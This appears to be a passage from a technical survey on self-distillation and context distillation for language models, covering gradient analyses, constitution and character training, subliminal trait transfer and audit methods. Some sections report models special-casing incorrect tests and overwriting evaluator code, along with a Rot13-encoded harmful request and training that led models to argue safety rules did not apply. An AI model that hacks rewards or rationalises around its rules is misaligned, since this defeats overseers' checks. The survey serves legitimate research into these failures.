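The theoretical case for these methods assumes that a model with a solution in its prompt approximates the best small improvement on the current student. Adhinarta and colleagues work out what follows if that is true. For one problem, let $Q$ be the student's distribution over whole answers, and let $R(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The ideal teacher is

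$$P^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,Q(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one and $\beta$ sets how strongly the teacher stays close to the student. If the student is right 30% of the time and $\beta$ is 1, the ideal teacher is right 54% of the time.

With this teacher held constant, the gradient of the reverse KL is

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P^*)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\Big[\Big(\log Z-\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log Q(y)\Big]=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[R(y)].$$

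The term with $\log Z$ disappears because the student's probabilities always sum to one, so $\nabla_\theta\log Q(y)$ averages to zero. This leaves the gradient of the expected reward, multiplied by a negative constant. The gradient of the forward KL has the same direction but a different constant, $(e^{1/\beta}-1)/Z$. A gradient step that reduces either divergence therefore moves the weights in the direction that most increases the chance of a correct answer.

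The ideal teacher $P^*$ multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so long, hesitant answers make up the same share of correct answers as before. A real teacher departs from this ideal. In Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning data, the model's correct answers averaged about 12,000 tokens without a solution and 2,000 with one. A teacher that produces these shorter answers changes the style of the answers as well as how often they are correct, and the student has to copy both changes.

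### The measured gradients

Adhinarta and colleagues checked whether actual updates point in a useful direction. They computed the gradient of each method on its training problems and compared it with the GRPO gradient on unseen problems, which estimates the direction that improves performance there. For an update $g$ with a small step size $\eta$,

$$J(\theta+\eta g)-J(\theta)\approx\eta\,\langle\nabla_\theta J(\theta),\,g\rangle,$$

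where $J$ is the expected reward on unseen problems. A positive cosine similarity between the two directions means that a small enough step should help, and a negative one means that it should hurt. The results for programming were:

| Training method | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.121 ± 0.011 | +0.070 ± 0.042 | +0.422 ± 0.091 |
| SDPO | −0.167 ± 0.063 | +0.013 ± 0.112 | +0.062 ± 0.028 |

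In mathematics, all 24 tested combinations of OPSD teacher and Qwen3 model had negative similarities, from −0.205 to −0.067, while the similarities for GRPO in direct-response mode ranged from +0.018 to +0.166. With Olmo 3, none of the mathematics values was clearly different from zero.

Noise doesn't explain the negative values, because the self-distillation gradients hardly varied between seeds. Their noise measure was at most 0.05, compared with 1.97 to 4.11 for GRPO. The signal is as steady as the method's supporters promise, but it mostly doesn't point towards higher reward on new problems.

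The measurement is less useful for predicting the result of a whole training run. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the OPSD updates with a thinking-mode teacher had negative similarities, yet direct-response accuracy rose by at least 13 points. SDPO on Olmo 3 had a slightly positive similarity, yet accuracy on unseen programming problems fell by almost ten points. The gradients describe only the first small step from the initial weights, and common optimisers rescale the gradient before using it. The proof also includes the effect of an update on which texts the student writes, but the usual code omits it, so even an ideal teacher wouldn't give a perfect match in practice.

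### Remedies and remaining uses

The simplest remedy is to ask the teacher to express more doubt. Kim and colleagues told it to solve the problem from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible. Its answers then averaged 31.4 words expressing doubt, up from 8.8 but still far below the 182.5 it averaged when it wasn't shown a solution. The student did slightly better than with the usual teacher prompt but still lost much of its accuracy.

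Other remedies keep a reward for correct answers. Hübotter and colleagues combined GRPO's credit, weighted 0.9, with SDPO's, weighted 0.1. The combination helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model, for which the teacher's signal is unreliable, but did slightly worse than SDPO alone on stronger models. Those tests reused the training problems, so they don't show whether the combination improves performance on new ones.

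According to Adhinarta and colleagues, *Self-Distilled RLVR* and Pan and colleagues' RLCSD keep GRPO as the learning signal and use the teacher only to adjust how much credit each token gets. The reward still depends on whether the answer is correct, which limits the harm from a teacher that pushes the model toward the wrong style. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL* also keeps the reward, but it reverses the teacher's signal to protect deliberation. Adhinarta and colleagues tested only the original forms of OPSD and SDPO, so their negative results don't cover these newer methods.

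There is still a good case for plain self-distillation when no reward is available. A developer may have expert examples but no automatic way to check new answers, which rules out GRPO. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, self-distillation beat fine-tuning on such examples by four points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by seven with a 14-billion-parameter model, but did worse with a 3-billion-parameter model. It took about 2.5 times as much compute as fine-tuning and four times as long.

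The method also worked for new facts. Shenfeld and colleagues used articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. Self-distillation reached 89% on questions about them, compared with 80% for fine-tuning on question-answer pairs and 91% for a model with the right article in its prompt. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, self-distillation scored 98% and fine-tuning scored 80%. The student has to store these facts, and longer reasoning would not help it recall them.

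Self-distillation is also reasonable for a narrow task if the developer doesn't need the model for anything else. SDPO scored nearly nine points higher than GRPO in chemistry, even in Adhinarta and colleagues' replication.

Overfitting doesn't matter when the aim is to solve one particular problem. Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO separately to each of nine programming problems that the initial model solved in fewer than 3% of sets of 64 attempts. GRPO can't start learning on such a problem until an attempt succeeds, but SDPO can learn from error messages before then. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. It also solved one problem that neither of the other two methods solved, after 321 attempts.

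## Turning instructions about behaviour into default behaviour

A description of how an assistant should behave is a fixed context, unlike a worked solution. Context distillation began with such a description. Askell and colleagues wanted a model to act as if their fourteen conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant were always in its prompt.

### The assistant prompt

Askell and colleagues measured the effect with about 200 test items, each with a better and a worse reply to a request, and checked which reply the model favoured. Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many but not all of their tests. The prompt also made larger models better at picking the harmless reply, even though none of the prompt's fourteen conversations shows the assistant refusing to help with something harmful. These models seem to have generalised from the examples to an overall character.

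People who chatted with the models slightly preferred the prompted ones to the distilled ones. The distilled models won 46% of comparisons with prompted models of the same size, at both 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models with only one of the conversations in their prompt won 44% and 47% at those two sizes. Distilling the whole prompt therefore worked about as well as keeping a single conversation in it, which takes little compute.

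Prompting and distillation also reduced toxic language by similar amounts when models had to complete a sentence. Some of this reduction may come from the request itself, because the researchers asked the prompted and distilled models to finish the sentence in a non-toxic way but gave the plain, unprompted model only the start of the sentence.

The evidence on capability is limited. Both methods slightly lowered accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On programming problems, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the two largest, but the researchers didn't run those tests on distilled models. Ye and colleagues' 2026 experiments with safety and medical prompts are better evidence that a student can equal or beat its prompted teacher on a narrower task.

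### Llama 2 and the problem of vague answers

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the models of that name, describes a simpler version. The developers put a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They sampled the model's answers, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the line removed from the prompts. The answers served as hard labels, and there was no written reasoning to keep or remove.

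They also wrote answer templates for different kinds of risk. In the misinformation template, they instructed the model to refute the false claim, add evidence and point the user to other sources. A reward model trained to judge safety scored answers written with a template higher than those written with the general safety line.

On ordinary requests, the safety line made answers worse and led the model to refuse harmless questions, so the developers used it only on adversarial prompts. Even on those prompts, it could turn a good answer into a vague one full of generic concerns, so they kept an answer generated with the line only if the safety reward model scored it above the original.

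The developers added the filter because safety scores rose for answers that had started low and sometimes fell for answers that had started high. Part of that pattern would appear even if they had only sampled a second answer to every prompt, because an unusually bad first answer is partly bad luck. A safety score is also an imperfect guard against evasiveness, since an answer that says almost nothing can be safe. Requiring that the helpfulness score not fall would have tested for evasiveness more directly.

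### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) applies the idea to models that reason before they answer. OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but without safety data. For each conversation, the developers:

1. put the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy in the system prompt;
2. sampled the model's reasoning and answer;
3. used a reward model with access to the policy to filter the results;
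4. removed the policy and fine-tuned the model on the remaining reasoning and answers.

Fine-tuning is followed by reinforcement learning with the same reward model. The fine-tuning uses sampled text instead of matching distributions, and the student still writes out its reasoning. Only the policy is removed from the input, and the student learns to recall it in its own words. In one example from the paper, a user encodes a request for untraceable payment methods by shifting each letter 13 places. The model decodes it, notes that the user wants to avoid the police, considers the policy on illicit behaviour and refuses. Because the model writes out these steps, its reasoning stays readable, which it would not if only the answers were distilled.

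OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted attempts to get around its safety rules better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests. The other models differ from o1 in far more than this training, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the policy contributed. OpenAI also says the training generalised well to out-of-distribution safety problems, but its announcement gives no figures for this.

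Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used a similar procedure as the second of three stages for teaching OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution, a document that sets out a model's rules or character. Their rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer six particular cheeses. The last two made any change easy to see because the model had no such preferences beforehand.

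The first stage was fine-tuning on invented documents about the rules. In the second, the model answered questions with the constitution in its prompt, and the researchers kept only examples whose reasoning and answer both followed it. They then removed the constitution from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples. The third stage was reinforcement learning, with another model judging the answers but not the reasoning.

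The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. Their broader behaviour improved less consistently. Lying on factual questions fell after the second stage but returned close to its original rate after the third, even though honesty was one of the rules the judge enforced. In a test of harmful actions by AI agents, models trained with two of the three versions of the constitution did somewhat worse than the original model.

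### Training a character

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained three small models to adopt eleven characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. A constitution of about ten first-person statements described each character. A different model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered requests with the constitution in its prompt, and the small model being trained, the student, answered the same requests without it. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the student to prefer GLM's answers to its own. Neither model's answers contained a separate rationale.

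The student then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on this text. So the student learned from another model through preferences in the first stage and from its own sampled text in the second, and neither stage trained it to match next-token distributions.

Maiya and colleagues' scores don't quite support their conclusion that only the malicious character noticeably reduced general ability. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a constitution that called for telling hard truths, and to 47.4% with the loving one. The standard errors are only about one point.

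*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trains the student to match the teacher's output distribution, using on-policy distillation with reverse KL on open-ended questions about decisions. The frozen teacher has the constitution in its system prompt. The method removes the constitution from the student's prompt but keeps any reasoning in its answers.

The intended character dislikes risk, on the theory that a misaligned AI of this kind would rather accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating than gamble on seizing more. The constitution specifies how much risk to avoid through a utility function for an amount of money $x$ in dollars:

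$$u(x)=-e^{-0.01x}.$$

A coin flip for $100 has an average utility of −(0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5) = −0.684, the same as a guaranteed $38. An agent with this character should therefore take a guaranteed $40 over the coin flip, but take the coin flip over a guaranteed $5.

Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better on all four models than procedures for making decisions, and adding worked examples usually made the training less effective. All four models also developed a stronger preference for short-term rewards, which the researchers had not intended to teach.

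### Traits carried by unrelated text

A prompt about behaviour can affect everything a model writes, including text on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that training on such text can be enough to pass on a trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which applies context distillation to inputs unrelated to the context. The teacher has a system prompt saying that it loves cats, and is asked to continue lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything else and fine-tune a copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. This student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

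Cloud and colleagues saw the effect mainly when teacher and student had the same initial weights, and they gave a theoretical reason. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's initial weights by a small change $\Delta_T$. For the KL divergence on any set of inputs, the student's gradient is then approximately $-F\Delta_T$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly changes in the weights affect the predictions on those inputs. A small training step of size $\eta$ moves the student by $\Delta_S=\eta F\Delta_T$, so

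$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\Delta_T^{\top}F\,\Delta_T\ge 0.$$

The product can't be negative because $F$ has no negative eigenvalues. The first step of training on the teacher's predictions therefore never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about. The approximation fails if the two models start far apart. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theory covers only one step from the initial weights and doesn't guarantee the same direction later.

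The argument also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas a prompted teacher has the student's weights and a different input. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) partly address this in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the prompt acts much like a single vector added to the network's internal activations, which a small change in weights could imitate. Removing this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, and adding it without the prompt was enough to cause transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred best were those whose vectors most increased the preference when added directly to an untrained model. On this account, transfer between different models fails because they represent the same trait with different vectors.

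Other experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices that are added to them. Transfer was strongest with matrices of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student's system prompt. One student was given Qwen's default system prompt and trained on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals when that prompt was present, but in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. The rate before this training was 8.9%. A developer could easily miss unwanted traits by testing under a different system prompt from the one used in training.

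Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree that LoRA is necessary. They produced transfer in a 160-million-parameter model while training all its weights. They also found transfer between models with different initial weights, though it was much weaker. For each pairing of models, they counted the runs in which the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student:

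| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 |

The "same model" row is the relevant one for context distillation.

Tang and colleagues also tried distribution matching on student-written text, with a teacher fine-tuned to favour an animal. They removed mentions of the animal from the text, but the preference still transferred, because the teacher still gave the animal's name some probability at positions where the student had written something else. Leaving animal names out of the loss as well greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it. Filtering the text is a weaker safeguard with soft labels than with hard ones.

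Soft labels also need less data. Training repeatedly on a few hundred distinct texts gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts gave. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that training on sampled numbers requires independent samples to average out the noise, which more training on the same samples can't do.

### Good answers written under a bad prompt

Changing the prompt between generation and training can also have side effects when the changed text is related to the behaviour. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment on programming problems with one incorrect test case each. A model can pass every test only by adding a special case for the incorrect one, which counts as a hack. The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and it did so 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions,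 first using another model as a judge and then checking samples by hand. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples without the prompt that encouraged hacking.

The trained model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers trained on the honest solutions with the original prompt left in place, hacking fell.

The reasoning in the training examples probably caused the increase in hacking. Half of the rationales mentioned the test cases and 32% included a stated intention to pass them, although none of the final programs hacked the tests. A student that matched these examples perfectly would never hack, so the increase must come from the student learning some parts of the examples faster than others.

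Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a model thinks about passing the tests on 10% of problems, and hacks on 30% of those problems and 2% of the rest. Its overall hacking rate is 4.8%. If training makes it think about the tests on 50% of problems but lowers its hacking rate on those problems only to 20%, the overall rate rises to 11%. For a model that already thought about the tests on half of the problems, the same training would lower the overall rate from 16% to 11%.

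The results on other models fit this pattern. The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, training without the hack-encouraging prompt led to more hacking than training with it. The effect appeared in models other than the one that wrote the examples, so it isn't purely subliminal. The researchers had not trained models on the programs without their rationales, which would show how much the reasoning contributes.

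Reversing the change of prompt can be useful. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains the model on them under a prompt that permits it. This kept models from learning to flatter users, write special cases for incorrect tests, overwrite the code that evaluates them, or satisfy a grader at the expense of good answers. In both directions, the student learned from the difference between the two prompts as well as from the answers. A developer distilling a system prompt should therefore filter the reasoning as well as the answers, as Khursheed and colleagues did.

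### Unfamiliar requests, long conversations and conflicts

Dhoot and colleagues most directly tested whether distilled behaviour carries over to unfamiliar requests. They trained students only on free-form questions, then tested them on menus of gambles with stated probabilities. The Gemma students nearly matched their prompted teachers, while the Qwen students improved much less. The researchers then changed the format, for instance by replacing the probabilities with words such as "likely" or by having the model act through a software tool. In these tests, the best student from each Qwen model made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on answers to the menus. The directly trained Gemma models did as well as the distilled ones or better. The Qwen figures come from the best of twelve constitutions, which biases the comparison towards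 distillation.

One Gemma student, a 31-billion-parameter model, learned to be cautious but not how cautious to be. On gambles where the intended character would be nearly indifferent, it answered without calculating and was too cautious every time.

There is much less evidence on long conversations. Maiya and colleagues had the original model write a first reply, then asked the trained model to "tell me more". A classifier tried to identify the intended character from this second reply. Its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.66 to 0.84 after the preference stage alone, and 0.86 to 0.95 after the student had also trained on its own reflections. This tests whether the model recovers from one out-of-character reply, but not whether the character lasts through dozens of turns. In Meta's safety tests, *Llama 2* and other chat models were generally more likely to give unsafe answers in conversations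 of several turns than to single requests. Those models had also undergone other training, so the result is a reason to test distilled behaviour in long conversations but does not show how well it lasts.

To test how models handle conflicting instructions, Maiya and colleagues added requests to stop role-playing and answer naturally. Prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while trained models were the most likely on average to stay in character. This makes sense because a model can drop a role it was given in a prompt, whereas training changes its default behaviour. Staying in character is useful when a user is trying to get around safety rules, but it is a drawback when someone reasonably asks a sarcastic assistant to be serious.

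In a harder test, Khursheed and colleagues trained their models further, using reinforcement learning to reward them for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b answered 82% of new requests of this kind, up from 8%. The models with a constitution answered 60%, but by 120 steps they answered about as many as the original. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm resisted the training about as well, so the rule doesn't explain the delay.

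The constitution had more effect on how the models justified their answers. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife was only a small weapon, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. Putting the constitution back in the prompt did not bring the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level.

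## Checking what the context contributed

One measure of success is the share of the gap that training closes. Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the student's scores before and after training, and $T_0$ the score of the untrained model with the context in its prompt. The share is the student's gain divided by the teacher's initial lead:

$$G=\frac{S_1-S_0}{T_0-S_0}.$$

In Snell and colleagues' instruction experiment, the student closed (34.7 − 9.0) / (43.4 − 9.0), or about 75%, of the gap. The teacher's score has to be measured before training. If a moving teacher fell from 43.4 to 20 while its student rose from 9 to 20, dividing by the final gap would give 100%, although the student had closed only 32% of the original gap. The measure is also unreliable when the gap is small. Ye and colleagues' mathematics student closed 148% of a four-point gap, but a one-point error in the teacher's score could make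 that 118% or 197%.

A high $G$ doesn't show that the context caused the gain, because the instruction student may mostly have learned which task to do. A low divergence doesn't show it either, because the divergence falls when the student copies anything about its teacher, including its thinking mode. Divergence also doesn't track accuracy reliably. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, one model's divergence rose from 0.26 to 0.46 during training while its accuracy rose by 4.1 points, and another's divergence fell from 0.11 to 0.09 while its accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

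To find out what the context added, we need a reference-free control, which is a student trained in the same way with the context left out. If its score is $S_\varnothing$, the gain splits into two parts:

$$S_1-S_0=(S_1-S_\varnothing)+(S_\varnothing-S_0).$$

Only the first part depends on the context. The second part can be large in OPSD, where the teacher's thinking mode can also change the student.

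### Six versions of each solution

*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* measures the two parts with AMPLE-MATH, a new set of 5,319 math problems. Each problem has six references that end in the same answer but present the reasoning differently. As in the original OPSD, a frozen teacher in thinking mode scored direct-response attempts of up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers trained on 1,536 of the problems and tested the students in thinking mode.

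The table gives the gains of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, in percentage points. The model initially solved 80.2% of 384 held-out problems and 36.8% of the problems from three competitions.

| Teacher's reference | Average tokens | Held-out problems, step 100 | Competitions, step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Correct answer only | 13 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
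| Central method | 76 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| List of steps | 284 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Clean solution | 526 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Narrative summary | 841 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

On the held-out problems, the student whose teacher had no reference improved more than half as much as the best student. On the competitions, it did better than four of the six students whose teachers had a correct reference. Giving a teacher the wrong answer did no visible harm.

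Across three training runs, the clean solution increased the gain on held-out problems by an average of 1.3 points over the gain without a reference, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.4. But the researchers compared six references, so one could look good by luck. They tested significance on a single run, in which the clean solution had a larger advantage of 1.8 points. The p-value was 0.024 before correcting for the six comparisons and 0.15 afterwards. A small benefit is plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

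Both parts of the gain were largest on problems that the initial model had failed in four direct-response attempts. On these problems, the reference-free student gained 4.0 points and the student with clean solutions gained 7.0. The initial model could already solve them 62% of the time in thinking mode, so training probably made an existing ability more reliable, which is easier than teaching a new one.

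The reference made a clearer difference to SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. After 50 steps, training with the full trace had raised its accuracy by 2.6 points and reference-free training by 0.6, so the trace added 2.0 points. By step 100, both students had fallen below the initial model, by 2.2 points with the trace and 5.3 without it.

With the same references, scores fell when the students wrote long thinking-mode attempts during training. Averaged over three kinds of reference, the Qwen3 model scored 83.6% after 50 steps of training on short direct-response attempts and 76.0% after training on long ones. With the full trace as the reference, SmolLM3 rose from 82.2% before training to 84.8% after training on short attempts, but fell to 78.0% after training on long ones. In both cases the loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which include all of a short attempt but only the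 opening of a long one. The comparison therefore changes the mode, the length and the share of the text that the teacher scores.

The researchers also edited the loss to test whether lost hesitation was a cause of damage. Teachers with references lowered the probability of words such as "wait" and "check", so in the runs with short attempts the researchers excluded those words from the loss or cut their weight to a tenth. The students' use of the words changed by about 1% or less, and accuracy didn't improve. Lost hesitation could still be a cause, because removing a penalty on sampled words is different from encouraging a model to reconsider.

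For the long attempts, the researchers either extended the loss to the first 4,096 tokens or spread it over four separate windows. Each change seemed to add about four points. However, they had used a separate set of problems to choose where to stop each run, and had stopped the new versions at step 25 and the original at step 50. When they compared all three at step 25, the new versions' advantage was less than one point.

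### What other audits found

Other audits from August to November 2026 show that models can improve without the correct solution, but their results differ on how much the solution adds. Shrestha and Tessier kept the student in direct-response mode during training and varied the teacher's mode and reference, using either mathematics or science problems. Qiu and Agarwal set the modes of the teacher, the student and the final test separately.

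The next table compares students whose thinking-mode teachers had the correct solution with students whose thinking-mode teachers had no reference. All models are from the Qwen3 family, and all students trained on direct-response attempts. A positive number means the solution helped.

| Experiment | Test mode | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMPLE-MATH, clean solution | Thinking | +1.3 | | |
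| *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation* | Thinking | −0.2 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| Shrestha and Tessier, mathematics | Thinking | | | +0.1 |
| Shrestha and Tessier, mathematics | Direct-response | +4.1 | +9.1 | −0.9 |
| Shrestha and Tessier, science | Direct-response | | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Qiu and Agarwal, mathematics | Direct-response | −1.4 | −15.2 | −8.6 |

In thinking mode, the solution adds little. In direct-response mode, its apparent effect on the same 4-billion-parameter model ranges from +9 to −15 points. The two studies used different training problems and stopping points. Shrestha and Tessier chose the best saved version of each student, while Qiu and Agarwal's figures come from step 100. At step 20, Qiu and Agarwal's students with solutions led by 1 to 2 points. The stopping point can therefore change the sign of the effect, but it probably can't explain the whole difference between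 the studies.

Answer length also matters. In direct-response tests of the AMPLE-MATH students, the reference-free Qwen3 model scored 10.8 points higher than the one trained with full traces. When the researchers graded only the first 4,096 tokens of each answer, the reference-free model scored 4.0 points lower, so its advantage came from answers that took longer to finish.

If the teacher and student also use the same mode, a reference-free student has nothing to learn. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, therefore gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it that the example was neither a solution nor a hint. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model with both roles in direct-response mode, averaged over three competitions:

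| Teacher's extra context | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 18.7% |
| Nothing | 0.8% |
| Correct answer only | 15.3% |
| Correct solution | 23.1% |
| Solution to another mathematics problem, varied | 26.1% |
| Solution to one algebra problem, always the same | 28.5% |
| The same algebra solution with an error in it | 29.6% |
| Solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| Solution to a physics problem | 15.9% |

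Each row comes from one training run, so small differences mean little. But repeating a single algebra solution throughout training worked at least as well as giving each problem its own correct solution. The choice of example still mattered, since the physics and 1 + 1 examples made the model worse.

The collapse with no extra context is odd, because a model trained to match itself should not change. Perhaps the prompts differed, or the optimiser, which enlarges very small gradients, turned rounding errors into real updates. Either way, the collapse suggests a fault in the set-up more than a benefit from having a solution.

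Shrestha and Tessier also found that giving the teacher another problem's solution worked better than giving it the correct one when teacher and student were both in direct-response mode. Their 8-billion-parameter student averaged 67.6% on four mathematics tests with mismatched solutions and 59.5% with correct ones. However, these runs used an unusual cap of 0.0000001 on each vocabulary entry's contribution to the loss. If the cap works as in the original OPSD, one this low can push the student away from its teacher, as clipping did in the addition example, and this may be why mismatched solutions did better. The 8-billion-parameter student's predictions shifted in the direction opposite to the correct reference's effect (cosine similarity −0.23), but the 4-billion-parameter student's shifted in the same direction (+0.30). Their comparison of hints, answers and full solutions used the same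 cap.

Zheng and Dou (2026), in *Shuffled OPSD*, went further with a thinking-mode teacher and a direct-response student. Replacing the correct solution with an unrelated one changed average accuracy by at most 0.55 points at all three model sizes. They then removed the problem itself from both prompts, leaving only a general instruction and, for the teacher, the unrelated example. The 1.7-billion-parameter model still rose from 35.7% to 41.8%, compared with 39.3% for ordinary OPSD, and the two larger models also improved. The students had no problem to solve, so they can't have been learning how to solve particular problems. Each result again comes from one run.

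The correct solution seems to contribute in some settings. On AMPLE-MATH, replacing the clean solution or the list of steps with one of similar length from another problem lowered the score by about two points, and both differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation*, which kept teacher and student in the same mode, correct solutions raised the average accuracy of five models by 0.9 points when attempts were at most 256 tokens, while unrelated solutions lowered it by 0.7. With attempts of up to 1,024 tokens, both kinds of solution lowered it by about a point.

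Qiu and Agarwal's strongest evidence that the context contributed comes from a variant called Purified OPSD. It also runs the frozen model with the solution but without the problem, and discounts tokens that the solution alone makes likely. With teacher and student both in thinking mode, this variant raised average accuracy on five competitions by 0.7 to 1.9 points after 100 steps, while ordinary OPSD lowered it by 1.9 to 3.6. A teacher without the solution would have changed nothing, so the improvement had to depend on the added text. Training with another problem's solution would show whether that text has to be the correct solution.

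### A checking procedure

A developer can distinguish between these explanations by training a few extra students and testing them in more than one way. All the runs should start from the same weights and use the same training problems.

| Check | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Leave out the reference | The gain comes from the teacher's mode or prompt format |
| Use another problem's reference of similar length | Any worked example would have helped as much |
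| Put teacher and student in the same thinking mode | The student has only learned to reason at greater length |
| Test on unseen problems | The student has memorised its training problems |
| Test on other domains | The student has lost other abilities, or the gain is narrow |
| Use equal training steps and answer lengths | One student trained for longer or wrote more |
| Choose the checkpoint on separate data | The reported version was lucky on the test |
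| Restore the context after training | The model has stopped using the context, or has not absorbed it |

The reference-free run is most informative when the modes differ. When they match, the model should hardly change, so the run serves as a test of the code. For a system prompt, a better control is a short prompt that only names the task. If a student trained with that control does as well as one trained with the full prompt, the detailed instructions added nothing the test could measure. A mismatched context can also reveal a shortcut, as the wrong task numbers did in Snell and colleagues' experiment.

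One run per condition is rarely enough. Four AMPLE-MATH runs that differed only in their random seed varied by up to 1.8 points, more than the 1.3 points that the clean solution added.

Testing on unseen problems matters even if the model had failed the training problems. Qiu and Agarwal selected questions that their models had missed in 12 attempts, yet the untrained models solved 7% to 24% of them at least once in eight new attempts. Some apparent progress on such questions is therefore due to chance. Testing on the training problems can also hide a failure to generalise, as it did in the original SDPO programming results. The reference-free control is worth repeating in other domains, since Shrestha and Tessier's solutions helped the 4-billion-parameter model in mathematics but not in science.

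Training two students for the same number of steps doesn't make the comparison fair if one writes much longer answers. Developers should compare accuracy at several token limits and report how many answers reach each limit. Cutting saved answers short and grading what remains takes little compute, but it doesn't show how the model would answer if told to be brief, so developers should separately test any limit that matters in use.

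The data used to choose a checkpoint should not be used to calculate the final score. Shrestha and Tessier chose their mathematics checkpoints using MATH-500 and AIME 2024, then included both in the reported averages, which biases those averages. The peak scores from Tian and colleagues have the same bias. Using separate data removes it, but the loss-window experiment shows why developers should also compare all students at the same training step.

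Measurements of the teacher's predictions can't replace these runs. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* gives a counterexample with two yes-or-no problems. The student has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the correct answers with probabilities $\sigma(\theta)$ and $\sigma(-2\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Both probabilities are 0.5 at $\theta=0$, and raising $\theta$ slightly lowers the second about twice as much as it raises the first. One teacher gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.54 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.54. The teachers are equally accurate on average and equally far from the student, but a small step towards the first raises $\theta$ and makes the student worse overall, while a small step towards the second lowers $\theta$ and makes it better. Comparing gradients on unseen problems would reveal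 this difference, but it predicts only the effect of the first small step.

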